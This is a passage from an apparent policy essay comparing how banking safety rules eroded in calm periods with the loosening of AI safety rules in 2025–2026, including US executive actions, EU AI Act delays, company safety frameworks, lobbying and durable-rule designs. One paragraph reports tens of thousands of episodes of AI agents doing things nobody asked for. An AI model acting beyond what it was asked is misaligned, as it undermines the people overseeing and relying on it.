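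Trump signed the final version on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. In the official text, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets the model, though news reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

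Ten days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply with the export-control directive. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws found this way were minor ones that other public models could also find. A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The government had lifted the controls by July 1, though it at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organizations (MLex,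 2026).

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners in late June because the government asked for a limited release. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8. In August the administration completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it had no plans to. The framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

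Critics on the left and the right argued that compliance was not really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as involuntary preapproval. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

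These events tightened the rules, and the new controls are stricter than anything in the 2023 order. But they depend on officials' discretion and an unpublished document, so the administration could relax them without repealing anything, and the public might not notice.

### Delay in Europe and no bill in Britain

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. They include requirements for risk management, good records and human oversight.

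In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI, and in 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed. Most now start in December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, a year late. The Commission said that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to cut costs for European business. The first reason is fair, since companies can hardly prepare for requirements that nobody has spelled out, but the standards were late partly because the work had been slow. The people the duties were meant to protect must now wait longer for that protection. The duties for the most powerful models stayed in place.

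Britain has had no comparable rule to loosen. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill and wanted international principles to come first. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime.

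### What companies changed in their own frameworks

Most frontier AI developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them. Several of the most important promises have since become conditional.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind | February 2026: would delay if it believed it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant |
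| OpenAI | December 2023: could release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | April 2025: could release more capable models with sufficient safeguards, and "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: had no separate category for manipulation | September 2025: added one for harmful manipulation |

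Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But the condition weakens the promise most when competition is intense. OpenAI's version has some protection, since the company said it would publicly announce any such change and first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

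AI companies have loosened some rules and tightened others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation as one. Anthropic's new policy also commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

These frameworks matter more now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow them. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. Each company therefore decides, within broad limits, how strict its obligations are.

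### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose quickly. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* calculates from disclosure reports that eight of the largest technology and social media companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying on all subjects.

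The frontier AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their spending has grown faster. The table combines 2025 figures from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* with figures from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, and OpenAI's figure for that quarter is this total minus Anthropic's spending.

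| | First quarter 2025 | All of 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | nearly $3 million | $1 million | about $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Lobbying totals like this one don't measure opposition to safety rules. They cover subjects such as export controls and antitrust, and Anthropic has lobbied on AI safety standards while publicly supporting some regulation.

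Election spending shows the two sides more clearly. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and one set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money go to elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million. In total, the industry gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal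 Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York that included Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

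In November, most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This is very different from the lobbying on financial bills that Igan and Mishra studied, in which financial firms vastly outspent consumer groups. It is also the opposite of Culpepper's quiet politics, because many voters now care about AI. The 2026 results are therefore a poor guide to what the same money could achieve once voters lose interest.

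### Which reasons officials and companies gave

| Change | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission of the 2023 order | Barriers to innovation and American dominance | Competition, growth |
| Campaign against state laws | Fifty sets of rules, burden on companies | Legal uncertainty, cost |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | Missing standards, burden on business | Legal uncertainty, cost |
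| Abandoned draft of May 2026 | Loss of America's edge | Competition |
| Conditional company promises | Rivals that take fewer precautions | Competition |

The most common reason given for loosening AI safety rules is competition, by which American officials usually mean competition with China and companies mostly mean competition with one another. Altman's Senate testimony shows how far the argument shifted. In May 2023 he said that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

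The table does not list a belief that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence that officials didn't hold that belief, because "competitiveness" is easier to defend in a legal text, and someone who thinks a danger is small will naturally give more weight to the burden of guarding against it. The belief does appear in speeches. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

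### Warnings that did not come true

Some officials argued that earlier warnings had already proved wrong. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar abilities, whereas some forecasters had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. Sacks was also a leading supporter of overriding state laws. But his post came seven months after Trump rescinded the 2023 order, so it can't explain that decision.

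Critics of AI regulation can also point to an older example. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released the model nine months later, having found "no strong evidence of misuse". People who raise false alarms should lose some credibility, and a government that had frozen AI at the level of GPT-2 would have given up a great deal for little safety.

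How much a quiet year counts against a warning depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent a year and another puts it at zero. Three quiet years have a 94 percent chance on the first view and a 100 percent chance on the second, so an observer who started with even odds between the two views would end up only about 51.5 percent sure that there was no risk. If the first person had instead predicted an even chance of catastrophe within those three years, the observer would end up about 67 percent sure. Sacks's argument works against forecasters who expected a rapid takeoff by 2025, but it is only weak evidence against those who gave a small yearly risk or were worried about more capable models.

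Models also became more capable during those years, so GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. About sixteen months after rescinding the 2023 order, the Trump administration wanted early access to frontier models because of their capabilities. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, argued that "dismissiveness of the risks" had left the government without the experts or preparation it needed. Khan had a side in the dispute, but the order's reporting requirement would have given officials regular information about these models before they had to decide, within days, whether to pull one from the market.

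## Where the comparison between banking and AI holds and where it fails

No AI safety rule has yet been through a long period without a crisis, so anyone predicting how one would fare has to reason from other fields, most often finance. Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026) that governments are repeating with AI and online platforms the mistakes they made with finance before 2008. In both cases, he says, firms operate across borders, where regulators can't follow them, know far more than the regulators do, and change their products faster than legislators change the law. He also describes the European Union's delay of its AI Act as an old habit of simplifying rules before anyone has tested them.

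Paech's evidence comes from *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper with case studies of the 2008 crisis and of digital finance. The cases are good evidence of what goes wrong when regulators fall behind, but weaker evidence that long periods of stability cause them to fall behind, because they cover one major crisis and its aftermath. The timing also differs between banking and AI. The main American bank laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century, while the EU postponed its AI rules within two years of passing them.

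### The links that carry over

The benefit of a safety rule is at least as hard to see in AI as in banking. If tests lead a developer to add safeguards against misuse, nobody can identify the attacks those safeguards prevented. When a bank fails, people know which bank it was, but even the harm that AI does cause can be hard to trace. Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, gives the example of an AI coding tool that puts a security flaw into a program. The flaw harms the program's users, who may never have heard of the tool.

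The comparison is weaker for fading attention, because people can't forget a disaster that hasn't happened. According to Kolt, rare AI disasters may still get too little attention, because people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare but extreme events, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt is writing about governments failing to make rules rather than weakening them, but a legislator who overlooks a danger when drafting a law will probably also overlook it when someone proposes an exemption.

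The AI industry's gains from looser rules are concentrated, as in banking. Kolt compares unsafe AI to carbon emissions because developers bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause. But the public may also want looser AI rules. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, lists doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers among those who gain from better AI, and thinks they are too numerous and vocal for any government to hold development back indefinitely. A cut in bank capital, by comparison, might save a borrower a few cents a year on a $100 loan. Koonin's point applies mainly to rules that slow AI development. A requirement to report safety incidents has almost no effect on farmers, so only AI developers have much reason to oppose it.

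Rules can become outdated even faster in AI than they did in finance. Several proposals and laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that only a handful of models on the market exceed that figure. The threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. It will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, including some harmless ones, while more efficient training methods may allow a dangerous model to fall below it.

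Delay can also make a gap permanent. Paech points out that the EU is exempting AI systems that companies deploy before its new deadlines, so each postponement leaves more systems outside the rules. Kolt calls the general problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote of new technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for anyone to change it easily. Money market funds, which grew as a way around the caps on deposit interest and remained after the caps ended, fit this description well.

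Officials also know less than the firms. Paech notes that before 2008, some $60 trillion of bank-like business took place almost entirely out of regulators' sight. An AI regulator would struggle even to hire people who understand what firms show them, because a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills worries that officials who could earn much more in industry may become too deferential to it.

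AI firms don't fully understand their own products, a problem bank examiners rarely faced. An examiner who reads every loan file can make a fair estimate of a bank's losses. But as Kolt explains, a model may have abilities that no one, including its developer, has thought to test for. Giving officials everything the developer knows would therefore close only part of the gap in their knowledge.

### Why a quiet past says less about AI

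The risk of a banking crisis changes from year to year, but banks do much the same things as they did a century ago. AI models gain new abilities every few months. If the danger grows with those abilities, a quiet record is a poor guide to the next year. Suppose that the yearly risk of an AI disaster starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year:

| Year | Risk in that year | Chance of no disaster by the end of that year |
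|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 2% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 8% | 85.3% |
| 6 | 16% | 71.6% |

The chance of five quiet years in a row is about 85 percent, yet the risk in the sixth year is 16 percent. Someone who knew the total risk over the first five years, but assumed that each year was equally risky, would expect a risk of only about 3 percent in the sixth.

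Someone who starts with even odds between this view and the view that there is no danger should, after five quiet years, be 54 percent sure that there is no danger. But their estimate of the risk in the coming year should have risen from 0.25 percent to about 7.4 percent, because the danger, if it exists, has grown so much. If the possible danger were instead a constant 4 percent a year, the same five years would have lowered their estimate from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. Quiet years can therefore make someone more sceptical about AI risk and still give them more reason to want protection in the next year.

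This contrast with banking depends mostly on the assumption that the risk doubles. If the risk grew by 10 percent a year instead, it would be only 0.8 percent in the sixth year, and AI would look much more like banking. More capable models also aren't necessarily more dangerous, since safeguards can improve too. Kolt thinks that safety often fails to keep pace. He cites larger language models that gave less truthful answers to some questions than smaller ones did, and abilities that appeared suddenly and surprised researchers. Those examples show that safety doesn't automatically improve with capability, but they don't show how fast the risk of a disaster is growing, or whether it is growing at all.

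*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes AI safety buffers that, like bank capital rules, would tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods. Bank risk can build during a calm, as Minsky argued, but it falls after a crash or in a cautious year because banks sell assets and repay debt. Nothing similar happens when AI progress slows, because existing models keep all their abilities and people continue to find new uses for them. A pause in progress is therefore a good reason not to tighten the buffers further, but a weaker reason to relax them.

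### Few precedents, and perhaps no second try

Researchers can compare banking crises across many countries and three centuries, but AI has no comparable record. It will also be harder to compare places with and without a rule, a method that helped to separate good bank rules from useless ones. Kolt notes that companies often find it easiest to build one product that meets the strictest large market's rules and sell it everywhere. If a European rule makes a model safer in Texas too, a decade without serious AI accidents in Texas is little evidence of what would have happened without the rule.

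Banking has also had repeated chances to recover. Congress rewrote the rules after the crises of the 1930s, the 1980s and 2008, and each time it could use what the crisis had revealed. Letting rules erode and then repairing them is expensive, but a country can live with it. Kolt warns that some harm from AI may be irreversible, or so severe that no compensation could make up for it. In the extreme case, where people lose control of AI systems or an AI-designed disease kills a large part of humanity, there may be nobody in a position to write new rules after the first failure.

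The banking comparison may fail for an AI disaster that leaves governments unable to respond. How much that matters depends on how likely such a disaster is, and researchers disagree sharply about this. Governments could still respond to many plausible AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week. For those, the banking pattern may be a reasonable guide, which would mean that the response fades after a few years.

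### Differences that could help

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so an AI regulator could know every developer well. Lawfare reports that every major developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates on managing risks but has no legal authority. But Olson thought that small groups with a lot at stake lobby most effectively, and a regulator with only a few firms to watch may come to depend on them.

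Koonin doubts that the small number of AI companies helps regulators much. Banks can't escape their supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its rules could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted new models under government pressure, which suggests that he understates the government's power over companies that stay. But those cases involved only large American companies and a short restriction, and the government has much less power over a foreign developer or a model that people have already downloaded.

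Another difference is that AI often goes wrong in public. Bank failures were so rare during the mid-century calm that voters and officials had few reminders of the danger. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on AI self-regulation, thinks such incidents have made AI regulation an urgent political question.

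These near misses are the kind of evidence that banking mostly lacked during its quiet decades, and they might keep attention from fading. But if thousands of incidents cause little damage, people may get used to them and take the next one less seriously. Attention also doesn't guarantee action. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a new AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes how that effort got stuck. Parekh says governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

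Finally, people began to worry about AI before any disaster. Congress enacted deposit insurance only after a crisis, while California and the EU wrote rules for frontier AI without one. This gives governments a head start. But rules based on a forecast may also be easier to attack than rules based on a past crisis, since even a banker who doubted in 1950 that 1933 would happen again knew that it had happened.

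### The case that overregulation is the larger danger

Some critics think the main risk is that early fear will produce bad rules that last. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it with ordinary tools. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm. Licensing powerful models, for example, would leave a few companies in charge of the technology, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relied on it. Rules written too early may also keep categories in place after changes in the technology have made them obsolete.

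Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also reject attempts to put a probability on AI disasters, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

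This objection applies to the doubling example too. The example shows how a quiet record can mislead, though nothing supports choosing 0.5 percent over 0.005 percent. But if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that it is small. Kolt would give more weight to the worst outcomes when probabilities are unavailable, though he admits that caution has drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help regardless of which view is right.

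Some historical evidence supports the fear of lasting overregulation. The Bubble Act may have held back English finance for nearly a century. Nuclear accidents set off a backlash that most people think badly limited the use of nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power for a different reason, to explain why countries may not race one another to cut safety. It is a better example of overreaction to accidents than of fear that came before them.

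Koonin often agrees with these critics, but his argument implies the opposite about how long the rules would last. He thinks much AI regulation would be harmful. In his view, tests before release would probably not work, paperwork could turn into "compliance theater", and rules that slow only Western developers would hand the lead to others. Yet he calls the politics of sustained restraint "probably unsustainable". If he is right, a country that overregulates AI will suffer for a few years and then loosen its rules, and the rules it is most likely to drop include any that turn out to be necessary.

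Some AI safety rules may erode while others last too long. In banking, limits on branching had defenders among the banks they protected, while capital requirements had few. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, suspects that leading AI companies support direct federal regulation because it would keep out new rivals. He offers no evidence about their motives, but if he is right, licensing could outlive its usefulness while incident reporting and outside testing weaken.

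Some writers deny that safety rules have to cost much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to Britain's regulatory sandbox, which since 2015 has let firms try out new financial products under supervision. It also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said clear regulation would do the most to help digital asset markets grow. This is thin evidence about AI, since investors who want clear rules for cryptocurrency may not want strict ones. Wills replies more practically that governments could gather information and build expertise first, hold off on rigid rules, and tighten later if they find serious risks. That would limit the damage from early mistakes, but it requires a future government to be willing to tighten rules during a calm, which banking regulators seldom were.

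The two sides are closer on current law than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Koonin would make frontier developers keep records of their safety tests for a government body to inspect. The two sides still disagree mainly about licenses, bans and the power to block a release.

### What would support or undermine the comparison

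Events over the next several years should test the comparison with banking better than argument can. It would gain support if governments loosened AI rules after quiet periods and cited the quiet as a reason, as the Federal Reserve did with banks' securities affiliates in 1996. So far, officials have mostly cited competition. The comparison would also gain support if oversight bodies lost staff while developers grew, or if the industry spent similar amounts and began to win fights it lost in 2026, once voters were paying attention to other subjects.

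Looser AI safety rules would not by themselves show that calm had eroded them. If the rules weakened just as quickly after serious incidents as after quiet years, or changed mainly when a different party took power, calm would not be the cause, and protections designed for quiet periods might miss the real problem. If the rules instead held through five or ten uneventful years, with regular inspections and real penalties, the comparison with banking would look wrong, or the erosion would at least look avoidable. Critics of early regulation would have the better case if strict rules stayed in force while people trying hard to find dangers tested repeatedly and kept finding little.

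Incident counts rise when more people use AI and when more investigators look for trouble, so a better measure would be serious incidents per million tasks, under the same reporting rules each year. If that rate fell while models improved, the doubling example would be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how fast AI spreads into high-stakes work, because their view depends on it spreading slowly enough for regulators to keep up. If a disaster followed the loosening of a rule, people would probably claim it proved more than it did. As with Glass-Steagall and the 2008 crisis, someone would still have to show that the old rule would have prevented it.

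## Designing AI safety rules that survive long quiet periods

A legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, but it can decide who has to act before a rule weakens and whether the public would notice. Research on how long laws last offers some guidance, though much of it concerns spending programs rather than safety rules.

### Which laws last

According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress cut, altered or ended many of them, especially after control of Congress changed parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik puts the chance that a program is changed or ended at 4 to 5 percent in each of its first ten years,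 and lower after that. At 4.5 percent a year, 37 percent of programs would be changed or ended within a decade.

The main bank laws of the 1930s lasted much longer than this before they weakened, and Patashnik calls the repeal of Glass-Steagall an exception. Dodd-Frank, which Congress loosened after eight years, and the American AI order of 2023, which lasted fifteen months, fit the pattern better. AI rules may therefore be most at risk before a long calm begins.

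Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a reform is more likely to last if it gives an organized group something to lose and weakens the institutions its opponents rely on. Airline deregulation did both. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that Congress abolished the agency that had defended the old system, some of the airlines that had benefited most from that system went bankrupt, and new airlines invested in routes that made sense only under deregulation. Dodd-Frank did much less to change the industry. Its benefits were spread across the whole public, and banks could go on lobbying the agencies that wrote the detailed rules. In 2013, Patashnik and Zelizer wondered whether people would still think the law necessary if stocks were booming ten years later, and Congress began to loosen it five years after they wrote.

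Findings conflict on how the vote for a law affects its durability. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by unified coalitions last longer than those written by diverse ones, which seems to favor one party acting alone. But they also found that Congress is more likely to amend a law that passed over heavy opposition, and Patashnik cites a study in which laws passed by a single party were more likely to be repealed. A coherent text that both parties vote for would be ideal, but it is hard to achieve because sponsors often win votes by adding exceptions and delays.

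Scheffler (2024), a study of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", bargains that make a law easier to pass but also easier to undo. Congress and the courts removed or cut back several of the act's most important provisions, some before they took effect. The European Union's AI Act may have involved a similar tradeoff. Its long phase-in probably made the law easier to accept, but also gave opponents two years to get the duties for high-risk uses postponed.

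Fading attention can also protect a rule. *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes a study of more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected after 1900. Such close votes could easily have gone the other way, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the vote itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. The most likely explanation is that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so nobody gets around to reversing the result.

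Banks are an exception, because a capital requirement costs them money every year and they keep thinking about it. The study also records whether some version of a policy survives, not how strict it is, so a capital requirement cut from 5 to 3 percent would count as surviving. It found hints that policies persist less when legislators can raise or lower them, as they can with taxes. This suggests that a duty to do something, such as let outsiders test a model, may last longer than a numerical requirement.

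### Automatic triggers

A trigger specifies in advance what will happen when a measurement crosses a threshold, so nobody has to win an argument for tighter rules during a boom. The countercyclical capital buffer in Basel III comes close to this. Regulators can require banks to hold extra capital, usually up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, when credit grows too fast, and can lift the requirement in a downturn. They start from the gap between credit, as a share of national output, and its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less and rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent at a gap of 10 points.

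The formula is only a guide, and regulators have used their discretion very differently. The Federal Reserve adopted its framework in 2016 and voted 4 to 1 in March 2019 to keep the buffer at zero, so it had nothing to release when the pandemic began a year later. Following the formula would have made no difference, because the borrowing before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that American credit was still below it.

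The Bank of England announced a buffer of 0.5 percent in March 2016 and cancelled it in July, after Britain voted to leave the European Union. It raised the buffer to 1 percent by late 2018 and cut it to zero in March 2020. By then it had decided that the buffer should be around 2 percent in ordinary times, and the buffer reached that level in July 2023. The British approach is more promising for AI because a requirement that applies in ordinary times doesn't depend on officials recognizing a boom.

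*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes safety buffers for models that developers use inside their own companies. The buffers would tighten automatically based on the computing power at risk, the hours of red-teaming, and a score for how robust the model's alignment is. Officials can measure the first two, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure alignment. A developer whose obligations depended on the score would also have a reason to improve it without making the model safer.

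Opponents can also remove a trigger before it is ever used. The Affordable Care Act created a board to recommend savings whenever spending per person in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, grew faster than a set rate. The government had to carry out the recommendations unless Congress passed its own savings. Spending grew slowly, nobody was ever appointed to the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018. Health companies had lobbied against the board from the start, and almost nobody had a reason to defend it.

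### Mandatory early intervention

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress limited regulators' freedom to delay action against weak banks. A 1991 law sorts banks into five classes by how much capital they have and sets out what regulators must do in each. An undercapitalized bank has to submit a plan to rebuild its capital and limit its growth. If a bank's tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take control of it, unless they document why another course would be better. The aim is to act while the owners still have something to lose and closing the bank would cost the insurance fund little.

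The law's record is mixed. Hundreds of banks failed after 2008, and the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the law had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. One reason is that capital signals trouble late, since it falls only once a bank admits its loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank was officially "well capitalized" until the week it failed. Still, regulators did not leave hundreds of insolvent banks open for years, as their predecessors had done with savings and loans.

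An AI version would attach required steps to the results of safety tests. Anthropic's original promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind was similar, but the company could rewrite the promise itself. A law would set the steps instead, and outsiders would do the measuring. The choice of measure would be crucial, because a count of serious accidents would signal trouble as late as bank capital does. A test of whether experts can get past a model's safeguards could give a warning before anyone was hurt.

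### Floors written into law

The Collins Amendment, a section of Dodd-Frank, bars regulators from setting large banks' capital requirements below those for banks in general, or below the general requirements in force when the law passed in July 2010. If a large bank calculates with its own model that it needs $6 of capital and the general rule requires $8, the bank must hold $8.

The largest banks currently calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways. The March 2026 proposals would require only one, which regulators presented as a simplification. Barr replied that the second calculation is easy for these banks, can catch risks that the other misses, and ensures compliance with the Collins Amendment. Because that amendment set the capital floor in law, Barr could base his dissent on a statute as well as on his own judgment.

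However, the floor offers limited protection because part of it moves with the general rule. The March proposals would also lower the requirements for most other banks. If the general rule in the example fell from $8 to $7, the floor would fall too. The 2010 level is fixed, but it predates Basel III, so it does little to protect the increases made since then. An AI law would do better to fix a specific duty, such as outside testing before release, than to tie its minimum to another rule that officials can change.

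### Independent funding

Patashnik and Zelizer describe denying an agency money as a way of weakening enforcement, one that is "largely invisible to the public". Dodd-Frank tried to prevent this by having the Federal Reserve fund the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so that the bureau would not need a yearly vote in Congress. This worked for more than a decade. Then, in early 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half.

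The Federal Reserve funds its own supervision of banks, yet its leaders cut the supervisory staff. Independent funding makes it harder for legislators to quietly underfund an agency, but it can't stop the agency's own head from shrinking it.

For AI, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on computing. The minimum protects against a hostile legislature or supervisor. The law would also need to specify how much of the money must go to testing and inspections, to protect against a hostile director.

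### Regular public stress tests

Stress tests make news even in years when nothing goes wrong. In the first American round in 2009, regulators published results for 19 banking groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. In later rounds, the Federal Reserve also reviewed large banks' plans to pay shareholders, and it publicly rejected Citigroup's in 2012 and 2014. When a bank nearly runs out of capital in a simulated recession, the result serves as an artificial near miss, a kind of evidence that was scarce during the mid-century calm.

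A test can also create false confidence if it leaves out the main danger. The Federal Reserve's stress tests, for example, didn't include the rising interest rates that ruined Silicon Valley Bank. An annual AI test would need new attacks every year, including some that developers shouldn't see in advance. The testers could publish which models failed and how badly, but publishing the method might help attackers.

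### Thresholds that update themselves

If Congress had tied Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold to the size of the economy, regional banks would have had a weaker case for raising it.

Thresholds in AI safety rules can become outdated within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It beat many larger models at coding and math, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power for California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, to cover it. Such models improve when given more time on each question, which a measure of training doesn't capture. A threshold based on dangerous abilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

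Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as poor protection against spies.

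But a fixed $1 billion threshold would become outdated too, because a company could develop a dangerous model for less as AI gets cheaper to build. Tying the threshold to the industry's spending would make this worse, since automatic updates could loosen the rules. If the leading companies doubled their budgets, the threshold would rise to $2 billion, and a company that still spent $1.5 billion would escape the rules although its models were as dangerous as before. Thomas would let the supervisor change the threshold and apply the rules to individual companies that had arranged their affairs to avoid it.

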